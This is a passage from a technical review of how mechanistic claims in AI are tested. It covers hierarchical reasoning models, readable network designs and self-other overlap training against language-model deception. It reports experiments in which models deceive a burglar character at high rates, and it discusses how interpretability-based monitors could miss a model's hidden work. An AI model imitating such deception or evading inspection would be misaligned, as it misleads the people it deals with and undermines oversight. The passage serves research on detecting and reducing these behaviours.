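Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that the two states needed no biological explanation. The slow state is the current answer, and the fast state holds the working notes. The same network can update both, because its input includes the puzzle only when it updates the notes. The table shows how many hard Sudoku puzzles each version solved.

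| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| Gradient through the last updates only | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

The last and most damaging change to the Tiny Recursive Model restored HRM's method of computing the gradient through only the final update of each module, which saves memory. Wang and colleagues had defended this method as closer to how the brain learns. They had also justified it mathematically, but their justification requires the states to have settled at a fixed point, where further updates change nothing. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that HRM was unlikely to have reached a fixed point after so few updates, and instead computed the gradient through a full cycle of seven updates.

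The Tiny Recursive Model needs no separate planner, but it still updates the notes six times for each update of the answer. Its success therefore does not show that having a fast and a slow schedule is useless. It also differs from HRM in so many ways that we cannot tell from their scores alone what caused the improvement. The ablations are better evidence, but most of them cover only Sudoku.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, compared looped and plain transformers that used equal computation. A four-layer transformer run eight times scored 40.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, while a plain 32-layer one, with eight times as many weights, scored 23.75 per cent. Another plain network with the same computation but fewer, wider layers scored zero, which suggests that the plain networks were hard to train and that better tuning might narrow the gap. The comparison supports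 looping but does not test the hierarchy.

Interest in the hierarchy has continued. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a survey of networks that reuse their layers, mentions CosmicFish-HRM, which adapts hierarchical recurrence to small language models.

### What the two states contain

Accuracy cannot show what happens inside the modules, so two groups examined them directly. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, gave HRM Sudoku puzzles with only one row or one cell missing. It kept the correct answer on only about 75 per cent, and sometimes failed with a single empty cell. The mathematics required the states to settle at a fixed point, but they had not. On hard puzzles, the error usually stayed level for many passes, then either dropped suddenly to zero or never did. Ren and Liu concluded that HRM was guessing rather than reasoning step by step. Without changing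 the architecture, they raised accuracy from 55.0 to 96.9 per cent by mixing easier puzzles into the training data and combining the answers from relabelled puzzles and several saved versions of the network.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) describes the process as gradual refinement, which seems to contradict this. But its curves average over many puzzles, and Ren and Liu also found a smooth average even though individual puzzles improved in jumps. Rodrigues and Kang also repeated the swap. A looped transformer with one state solved 51.4 per cent of their Sudoku puzzles, slightly more than HRM, while a plain transformer solved almost none. The looped transformer's score fell to 25.4 per cent with further training, so its small lead depends on when training stopped.

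They then replaced one of HRM's states with the same state from a different puzzle. On Sudoku, replacing the slow state pushed the answer towards the other puzzle's solution, and replacing the fast state had little effect. On mazes, replacing the fast state cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, while replacing the slow state did little until the last pass. The intermediate solution was therefore in the slow state for Sudoku and in the fast state for mazes.

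Suppose a company proposed a design like this as a safety measure, arguing that the slow module holds the plan and that inspectors can monitor it. High puzzle scores would not support that argument. Inspectors would be watching the right state on Sudoku, but on mazes they would miss most of the intermediate work. Better tools for reading the states might not solve this. Rodrigues and Kang's linear probes, simple classifiers that read a fact from a network's state, detected broken Sudoku rules with about 88 per cent accuracy. But removing the information the probes used affected HRM's answers no more than removing random information, so HRM did not seem to depend on it.

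A wrong explanation of why a puzzle solver works does little harm, because anyone can count the puzzles it solves. It matters more for a safeguard, which may face attacks and systems that nobody could test it on. The main reason to expect the safeguard to work there is the mechanism that supposedly made it work in the tests, and that reason disappears if an ordinary component does equally well in the mechanism's place. A wrong explanation can also mislead engineers about what to preserve. Someone who believed the original account of HRM might keep the two modules, remove the outer loop from training to save money, and lose most of the benefit.

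### Designing a fair swap

The replacement component determines which claim a swap tests, so it should lack only the property credited with the model's performance. Uniform routing was a good replacement in capsule networks because it removed only the mechanism that selects where to send each part. In the Tiny Recursive Model, reducing two states to one lowered the score by 15 points. A researcher who had run only that test might have taken the drop as proof of a hierarchy, but the network may simply have needed somewhere to store intermediate results. A swap should therefore preserve the number of states and change only how they relate to each other.

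The original system must also do well enough for a loss to be visible. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) added an extra nested state to HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model and Gao and colleagues' model, and found no consistent benefit. But they had only one graphics card and trained for far less time than the original groups, so no version they checked got more than one of the 419 test grids right with its first answer. If two versions both score about zero, the comparison cannot show that they are equally good. Using a single seed could also have misled them, because one nested version of HRM came within 0.3 points of the baseline on individual grid cells with one seed and fell 15.7 points behind with another.

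Neri and colleagues left the question open and planned a follow-up with a baseline that can solve the tasks, several seeds, controls that isolate the effect of the nesting, and criteria fixed in advance. The model is small, so such a test need not be expensive. At ARC Prize's price of about $150 a run, five runs each of HRM and its replacement would cost about $1,500.

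## Language models built to be readable

Researchers expected several benefits from capsule networks, including easy inspection. Anthropic and OpenAI each changed the design of a language model with easy inspection as the main goal, so that people could work out what the model's parts do. Anthropic gave up its approach after little more than a year. OpenAI's approach is newer, and researchers are still testing it.

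Developers mostly judge a language model by its behaviour. But a model that behaves well in a test may have no harmful aims, or it may have learned to behave well whenever a test seems likely. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so developers would have to look inside the model to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists early warning of unsafe or strategically misaligned behaviour as one aim of research into how models work internally. Many models now write out their reasoning, which helps monitors, but OpenAI calls relying on that alone brittle.

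### Superposition

A transformer has attention layers, which move information between words, and feedforward layers, made of neurons, which process the information at each word. A model would be fairly easy to read if every neuron stood for one feature, meaning a property of the text such as being in Korean, but most neurons do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

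The leading explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern of activity across several neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features to represent. The features can be three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

Each bracket gives the activity of the two neurons when that feature is present. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activity by the feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the results. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. If the first two features occur together, each gives a reading of only 0.5. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because two seldom occur together. But the first neuron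 reacts to all three features.

A layer with thousands of neurons can represent far more features than it has neurons by giving them directions at nearly right angles to each other. Elhage, Olah and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn such arrangements, called superposition, if the useful features are rare in the data. If superposition is why some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, then those neurons help the network, and removing them should make it perform worse. A method that appears to make neurons readable without hurting performance therefore deserves some suspicion.

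### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce superposition by changing the activation function. The usual function in transformers treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Suppose three neurons have inputs of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the neurons keep about 84, 11 and 4 per cent of their inputs. The outputs are 3.38, 0.23 and 0.04. The first neuron has twice the input of the second but about fifteen times the output. If a feature is instead spread evenly, giving each neuron an input of 2, every neuron keeps only a third of its input. A feature therefore has more influence on later layers if it has a neuron to itself.

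Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models, with and without SoLU, at five sizes from one layer to 64, and rated 60 neurons from each model. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes reading about twenty passages that activated it strongly, and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. The raters belonged to the research team but did not know which model a neuron came from.

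In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In the largest model, which had about 50 billion weights, the share was 42 per cent, compared with 33 without SoLU. That difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent subtler concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. SoLU also let them understand many neurons in the earliest layers, where they had made almost no progress before. One neuron deeper in a network responded only to numbers that gave a count of people.

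### The normalisation step

With SoLU alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary ones that were 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added LayerNorm, a normalisation step that subtracts the layer's average activation and divides the result by the spread. Each model then performed as well as an ordinary one within 5 per cent of its size, and training slowed by less than 1 per cent. The raters looked at the activations as they were before LayerNorm was applied.

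If every activation in a layer shrinks by the same factor, so does the spread, and normalisation removes the difference. The sum at the bottom of the SoLU formula is such a factor, so it cancels:

$$\text{LN}\!\left(\frac{x\,e^{x}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}\right) = \text{LN}\!\left(x\,e^{x}\right)$$

Strong neurons still outweigh weak ones, as in the example with 4, 2 and 1. But SoLU's other effect, shrinking a feature spread over many neurons, can disappear, because normalisation scales that feature back up when no stronger one is present.

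To check for this, one of the researchers took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description. After normalisation, the weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal, covered one neuron and was not blinded, but Elhage and colleagues still warned that SoLU may make some features readable by hiding others, and that someone who looked only at the activations before normalisation could wrongly believe they understood everything. They nevertheless considered SoLU an improvement, because they understood more features than before.

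### Why Anthropic gave up the approach

The ratings could not detect hidden features, because raters saw only passages that activated a neuron strongly. In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues write that this measure is probably a poor guide for designing models without polysemantic neurons. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt it.

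Anthropic also tried harsher methods, including models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That rules out superposition, which needs patterns across several neurons, but the neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a small calculation. Imagine a text with four equally common features, A to D, each followed by its own next word, and a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts one word in four perfectly and must guess among three words the rest of the time. If the neuron responds to A and B, the model always guesses between two words. The average losses are

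$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, so training favours it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would give every neuron in a language model a single meaning. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break down a trained model's activations into a longer list of features.

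This calculation takes minutes and needs no trained model, so it would have been an easy kill experiment for the idea of a fully readable network. Its result depends on the model having more features than neurons. With four neurons, the model could give each feature its own neuron and make no errors, so the calculation doesn't show whether a much wider network could avoid the problem.

### Weight-sparse transformers

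In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and restricted the connections between neurons by forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the weights in each matrix that were largest in absolute value and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. The researchers can also widen the network without adding nonzero weights, which makes neurons less scarce.

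They then looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular behaviours. They wrote twenty simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reach an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The nodes are neurons and the channels through which layers exchange information.

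During the search, the program freezes every node outside the circuit at its average activation over the training data. This step, called mean ablation, shows whether the circuit is sufficient for the task. Gao and colleagues also disabled the circuit and left the rest of the network intact. Performance fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary too. They were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

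The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit led Gao and colleagues to predict an error. The model determines how many brackets to close by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. When they tried long nested lists, the model closed too few brackets, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the size of a circuit, because there was little reason to expect the error without the explanation. But they studied only three circuits in this detail, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.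 In more complex circuits, many nodes still had several functions.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Modern chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros among a sparse model's weights break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models can never become as efficient as dense ones. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

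### Tests of the circuits in 2026

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on short stories in English. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and mixed results on the third. Drori then asked whether the search finds circuits the model uses or assembles new ones from available parts.

One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to continue a sentence like "when leo went to the woods" with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this from stories, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Real behaviour does take fewer nodes, but finding a small circuit that performs a task does not prove that the model uses that circuit.

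In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could do equally well by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on sentences with two names of the same gender. The full model got 81 per cent of those right, so it must have been matching the pronoun to the first name.

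Normalisation was again part of the problem. Removing nodes leaves less activity in the network, and the final normalisation step scales up what remains, so a few nodes can produce a confident answer. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. The change improved results on same-gender sentences in one model and worsened them in another.

Drori set the removed nodes to zero rather than to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. The tests therefore do not show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. A reply to the post proposes a stricter check, in which a second program searches for the set of discarded nodes that does the most damage when switched off. As in an adaptive attack on an image classifier, the tester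 actively looks for a failure.

Cross-layer transcoders, a related method, have a similar weakness. Researchers use these simplified replacement networks to trace circuits in dense models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests them on a toy model whose true workings are known. The transcoders can produce the right outputs while wrongly representing a calculation with several steps as a sum of one-step calculations.

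Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search for circuits and examined single weights. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule $f$ describing those places, such as "the word is *import* or *from*". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

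$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. A good rule has a recovery near 1, and restoring the weight everywhere else barely reduces the loss. A rule may apply to at most half of the text, which excludes rules that are true nearly everywhere. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a good rule, first on the text used to write the rules and then on ten new samples.

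| Model | Same text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Without a test on new text, the dense models would have looked far more readable than they are. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they learned from the same stories, and it still favours the sparse model by about six to one. But this test suits sparse models. A single weight in a dense model usually has too little effect to describe, and a dense model might have readable parts made of many weights. The rules also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

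### When the difficulty moves

Every measure of readability covers only certain parts of a network and certain inputs. When a design scores better, the network may be easier to understand, or the difficult part may have moved to parts or inputs that the measure doesn't cover. Gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples without removing them, is a similar problem.

| | Softmax linear units | Weight-sparse transformers |
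|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of neurons whose strongest activations fit one rule | Number of connections in the smallest circuit that does a task |
| Result that should have ended the work | Readable neurons also carry unrelated features when weakly active | Circuits are no smaller than in an equally good dense model |
| Where the difficulty could move | Weak activations, which normalisation scales up | Nodes outside the circuit, or inputs outside the task |

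Neither paper named such a result in advance. Elhage and colleagues found signs of the first one and reported them. But without a kill rule, they could reasonably call SoLU a net gain, and Anthropic gave up the approach only after considerably more work. A rule could have required raters to judge weak activations after normalisation too, and required the team to stop trying to remove superposition if the improvement disappeared. SoLU might still have been worth keeping as a research tool.

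Gao and colleagues tested their claim more strictly by comparing sparse and dense models with equal loss, and found much smaller circuits in the sparse models. But the size of a circuit means little unless the model uses that circuit. A better kill rule would also have required circuits to agree with the full model on new kinds of input, and to be much smaller than circuits for nonsense tasks. Both checks take little extra work once the search program exists, and Drori ran them on models with only two layers.

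A more general safeguard is to test whether the readable part accounts for the model's performance. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, suggests replacing a model's activations with values predicted from the written explanations and checking that performance does not fall. If important features were hidden in weak activations, the explanations would omit them and performance would fall. Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

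### The case for continuing

Gao and colleagues want to build a series of readable weight-sparse transformers, up to the ability of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and learn from them which circuits to look for in ordinary models. The largest would need at least 100 times the computation of a comparable dense model. That would be expensive even for research, and the computing cost would rule out commercial use, which Gao and colleagues never proposed.

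Studying only part of what a dense model does takes less compute. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second example worked less well. Gao and colleagues suggest training such a pair only on text that involves deception or refusal. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) tries to obtain circuits from a dense model without training a sparse one. Leo Gao also suggests making only part of a network sparse and using gradient routing, a training method that confines a capability to a chosen part of the network.

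Leo Gao mainly argues that understanding lasts longer than methods that merely happen to work. Future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail. One person who replied to the essay objects that full understanding is out of reach, because to answer a question about a model confidently, researchers must show that no hidden structure anywhere in it changes the answer. This is a serious objection to using circuits to prove that a model is safe, but it matters less when researchers use them to find specific faults, as they did with the long lists.

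Using sparse models to understand dense ones assumes that both work in similar ways. The evidence for this is still limited. The same words are hard to predict for both kinds of model, and they agree about as closely as two dense models trained from different seeds, but different mechanisms can produce the same errors. A better test would use many sparse circuits to predict unusual failures, record the predictions, and then check them on dense models. Circuits for nonsense tasks could supply a comparison set. If the dense models showed the predicted failures no more often than the failures in the comparison set, sparse models would be a poor guide to dense ones, and there would be little reason left to build them at such high cost.

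## Self-other overlap training

Self-other overlap training is meant to make a model less likely to deceive anyone. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at the company AE Studio proposed it in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). They define self-other overlap as the similarity between a model's internal representations when it reasons about itself and when it reasons about others in similar situations.

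The idea comes from research on empathy. Some neuroscientists think that people understand another person's experience partly by reusing the brain activity that represents their own. Carauleanu and colleagues cite studies of "extraordinary altruists", who show more of this overlap than other people in a brain region involved in empathy. People with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain, and are more likely to deceive. These correlations can't show that increasing the overlap would make a person more honest, let alone a language model. The method depends on the assumption that bringing a model's representations of itself and others closer together reduces deception, and that the model can still tell itself and others apart afterwards.

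### The training method

The method is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model. Each training example is a pair of prompts. One prompt begins "You intend to steal the {item}" and breaks off after "If you were required to recommend one room to yourself". In the other, Bob is the one who intends to steal the item, and the recommendation is to Bob. The program runs the model on both prompts, records the output of one attention layer each time, and adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared difference:

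$$L = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(A^{\text{self}}_k - A^{\text{other}}_k\right)^2$$

Here $A^{\text{self}}$ and $A^{\text{other}}$ are the layer's outputs for the two prompts, each containing $d$ numbers. A thief choosing a room for himself would pick the one with the item. If the model handles Bob's case the same way, it should send Bob to that room too, which is the honest answer. The training prompts contain no lies or correct answers, so the model cannot memorise honest replies from them. This makes the results more interesting than those of a method that rewards honest answers directly.

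### The burglar test

Carauleanu and colleagues adapted a scenario by Thilo Hagendorff in which the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains something cheap, such as a plastic fork, and another contains something expensive, such as an espresso machine. Only the model knows which object is in which room. The prompt gives it the goal of stealing the expensive object and keeping others from stealing it. Bob wants the same object and asks where it is. Sending him to the cheap object counts as deception.

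They fine-tuned three models with five seeds each and tested every resulting model on 250 versions of the scenario with new rooms and objects. They also tested seven rewordings, a treasure hunt, and an escape room in which Bob asks where the key is. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers before and after training. The last row shows the score out of ten on MT-Bench, a general test of conversational ability.

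| | Mistral, 7 billion weights | Gemma 2, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 73.6 / 17.3 | 100 / 9.4 | 100 / 2.7 |
| Seven rewordings, average | 56.7 / 12.4 | 98.4 / 9.9 | 100 / 0.8 |
| Treasure hunt | 100 / 99.7 | 100 / 0 | 99.6 / 0 |
| Escape room | 98.8 / 59.2 | 98.8 / 6.6 | 100 / 0.5 |
| MT-Bench | 7.26 / 7.30 | 8.81 / 8.40 | 8.96 / 8.50 |

Asking the untrained models to be honest with Bob made almost no difference. Mistral still deceived him 73.2 per cent of the time, and the other two always did. The drops in deception after training are far too large to be chance, and in the two larger models they carried over to settings that were not in the training prompts. However, every setting has two rooms and an object that the model is supposed to want for itself.

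The link between overlap and honesty is less clear. Carauleanu and colleagues measured the distance between self and other representations across all of each model's feedforward layers. It fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys, but stayed at 0.527 in Gemma, although Gemma's deception had dropped by 91 points. After this measure showed no change in Gemma, they measured its attention layers, where the distance fell from 11 to 7.67. But the loss acts directly on the output of an attention layer, so some decrease was to be expected.

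### Two versions with different figures

An earlier version of the paper appeared at a 2024 workshop. In that version, Carauleanu and colleagues tested only Mistral, and their loss compared the model's output predictions for the two prompts instead of its internal activity. The table shows both versions' results for Mistral before and after training.

| | Workshop version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
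| Burglar | 95.2 / 15.9 | 73.6 / 17.3 |
| Treasure hunt | 98.4 / 57.8 | 100 / 99.7 |
| Escape room | 100 / 94.6 | 98.8 / 59.2 |

In the workshop version, training helped in the treasure hunt and hardly at all in the escape room. In the later version, the pattern was reversed. The new loss might explain this, but it cannot explain why the untrained model deceived Bob 95 per cent of the time in one version and 74 per cent in the other. Both versions used the same model and scenario wording, and the model always chose its most likely next word. The objects, the prompt formatting or the numerical precision of the weights may have differed. Some difference not discussed in either version therefore changed the untrained model's result by more than 20 points. The reported error margins do not include this variation, because the five seeds vary only the training.

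The workshop version also mentions honest answers followed by strange justifications. One fine-tuned model correctly directed Bob to the espresso machine in the dining room, then added that the fork in the bedroom was "a decoy to mislead others".

### The reinforcement learning test

Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on two small simulated agents that move around a plane with two landmarks, one of which is the goal. Only the blue agent's input identifies the goal, so the red agent follows the blue one and gets stuck if it reaches the wrong landmark. They first trained a deceptive blue agent, rewarded when the red agent was near the wrong landmark, and an honest one without that reward. They then trained the deceptive agent further with the overlap loss while keeping its reward for deception, and it ended up behaving much like the honest agent.

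In this test, "self" is the blue agent's internal activity when the red agent is out of sight, and "other" is its activity when the program places the red agent in view. The loss therefore trains the blue agent to react the same way whether or not it sees the red one. An agent that ignores its follower cannot lure it anywhere, so empathy is not needed to explain the result. To check this, researchers could take the original deceptive agent and replace its information about the red agent's position with zeros, as the program already does when the red agent is out of range. If this made the agent as honest as the one trained with the overlap loss, the loss would have done little more than stop the agent from using the red agent's position. The check needs no training and, based on the paper's timings, would take about three hours on a laptop chip.

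On AE Studio's website, Carauleanu and colleagues describe a different experiment, in which agents on a grid tell each other where to find items. The paper does not include it.

### Evidence for behaviour and evidence for a mechanism

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on human-like failures in AI, such as deception, often claims more than its evidence supports. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

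- Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate in a certain test.
- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has a safety-relevant effect in realistic settings.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why it happens, and requires interventions and tests of rival explanations.

A study does not have to work through these levels in order. It can establish a narrow mechanism without showing any wider harm, but its claims have to stay within the level it tested.

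Their checklist asks researchers to list two to five rival explanations, measure general ability before and after any intervention, and add a control with harmless but unusual training data. To claim a mechanism, researchers should also show that the intervention changes the target behaviour more than closely related behaviours. Carauleanu and colleagues did measure general ability, and the burglar test is good behavioural evidence. But they also claim a mechanism, saying on their website that the method produces "genuine alignment" in how the model processes self and other, "not just surface-level behavioral changes". For the language models, the only comparisons are with the untrained model and with a request to be honest. Every fine-tuned model received the overlap loss, so the experiments can't separate the effect of overlap from that of fine-tuning itself.

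### Four missing controls

The quickest control is to have Bob sometimes ask for the less valuable object, such as the plastic fork. In the burglar scenario, the treasure hunt and the escape room, the honest answer is always the room with the object everyone wants, so a model that named this room regardless of the question would get a perfect honesty score. If the fine-tuned model still sends Bob to the espresso machine when he asks for the fork, it has not become honest. In one published answer, the model justified its choice of room by saying that the gaming PC there was more valuable than the pencil sharpener, which hints at this problem. The control also tests a broader worry about overlap, that a model may give Bob the right answer only when he wants what the model would want. An assistant has to keep its user's wishes apart from its own. The test needs no new training and would take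 less than an hour on saved models.

Training on unrelated prompt pairs would test whether the self-other contrast matters. This is a component swap, like replacing the two modules of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The loss, the layer and the number of training steps stay the same, but the pairs concern two other people, such as Anna and Bob, or match the self prompt with a sentence about something else. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) calls the original method "primarily intuition-driven" and notes that it depends on correctly identifying the self and other representations. Swapping "you" for "Bob" may change much of the model's activity besides these representations.

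Fine-tuning is likely to have side effects. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers to other questions were then misaligned. Fine-tuning on unrelated data can also seem to improve honesty. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), a standard set of chat instructions, included only as a control, produced high honesty scores. When a Chinese model rewrote the answers in that set, the scores fell back to about the original model's level.

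The result would count against the proposal if unrelated pairs achieved about three-quarters of the reduction in deception. Pairs about Anna and Bob start out more alike than pairs about the model and Bob, so the loss may barely change the weights. Researchers should therefore train until the weights have changed by a similar amount in each condition. They also need enough seeds, because with five per condition and the variation reported for Gemma, a difference of less than about ten points could be chance. Carauleanu and colleagues fine-tuned all three models with all five seeds in about 65 minutes on one graphics card, so each new set of pairs should take a few dollars of computing and perhaps a day of someone's time.

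Overlap training has to outperform ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers. Training on honest answers would almost certainly work on the burglar scenario itself, so the experiment should compare the two methods on the treasure hunt, the escape room and less similar tests. If training on honest answers generalized equally well and reduced the model's abilities no more, the overlap loss would have no practical advantage, even if its mechanism were real. A program can fill in the honest answers from the template, so preparing them takes about as much work as preparing the unrelated pairs. Carauleanu and colleagues used different settings for each model, which suggests some tuning, so training on honest answers should get as many tuning trials.

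A larger study could add reinforcement learning against deception, as in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025). That paper compares five measures of deception, and the one that tracks how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth correlated best with human ratings (0.79). A better burglar test might therefore have a second model play Bob and record what Bob comes to believe.

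The remaining control tests the model's ability to track what others believe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that to deceive someone deliberately, a model has to represent the false belief it is trying to create. GPT-3, an older model, could not deceive anyone even in simple scenarios, so a low deception rate can also be a sign of incompetence. The overlap loss is smallest when the difference between "you" and "Bob" has no effect on the layer, and the loss used for the language models had no second term to protect useful distinctions.

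Carauleanu and colleagues looked for this damage with a scenario called "Perspectives". The model finds an object in one room, Bob finds the same kind of object in another and mentions it, and the model has to say where Bob thinks the object is. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys 95.2 per cent of the time. But Bob's belief is true and stated in the prompt, so the model only has to pick the room mentioned with Bob.

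In a harder test, Bob would see the espresso machine in the dining room and leave before someone moves it, and the model would have to say where he will look for it. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, pair such stories with stories about outdated photographs, which involve no beliefs. They found, mainly in another model and partly in Gemma 2, that the same internal components handle both kinds of story. Poor scores on both would therefore still suggest that the model had lost something it needs for deception. Stories in which nothing moves would test for general confusion.

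It would count against the proposal if accuracy fell sharply when Bob's belief was false but held up when nothing had moved. The model's apparent honesty could then come from losing the ability to track false beliefs, which later training might restore. This test also runs on saved models and takes about an hour, but the model has to pass it before overlap training for the comparison to be useful. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) found that models released before mid-2025 failed every task that required acting on beliefs rather than describing them. All three models in the burglar test were released before then.

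Researchers could also look inside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Mistral-7B's attention activity to read both the model's own view of a story and a character's belief. Repeating this before and after overlap training would show whether Bob's beliefs had become harder to read. The test might take a few days, mostly to rebuild the classifiers.

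### How much a first study has to show

A defender could reply that a first study need only show that an effect exists. Carauleanu and colleagues call their scenarios simplified and say that harder tests should follow, including tests on models trained to hide their intentions for long periods. Some researchers hold a similar view, that demanding rigour too early can stifle exploration. In response, Gupta and colleagues agree that exploratory work has value, but object when researchers present its findings as confirmation.

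This reply is a good defence of the behavioural result, which is large and surprising enough to justify more work, but it doesn't cover the claim about the mechanism. It is also most persuasive when controls need a lot of resources, and here each one needs about as much as the original experiment or less. Gupta and colleagues also discuss the argument that severe risks may justify acting on weak evidence. That argument supports taking early signs of danger seriously. For a safeguard, though, the cautious assumption is that it does not work yet, so the same argument weighs against relying on weak evidence that it does.

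### An independent test of the overlap loss

No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the burglar test, with or without these controls. The closest work, *VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tests a modified overlap loss on a different problem. Wu and colleagues had models write examples that obeyed or violated a stated principle, then judge their own examples without seeing the original instructions. The judgements often contradicted the instructions. To reduce these contradictions, they fine-tuned three small models on labelled examples, with an added loss that made the representations of a model's own examples more similar to those of examples from elsewhere.

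They also ran two controls. One was ordinary fine-tuning, and the other was the full method, including the weighting of the two kinds of example, with the overlap loss switched off. The table shows how many percentage points the overlap loss added to accuracy on violating examples, compared with each control.

| Model | Over ordinary fine-tuning | Over the matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 5.1 | 19.4 |
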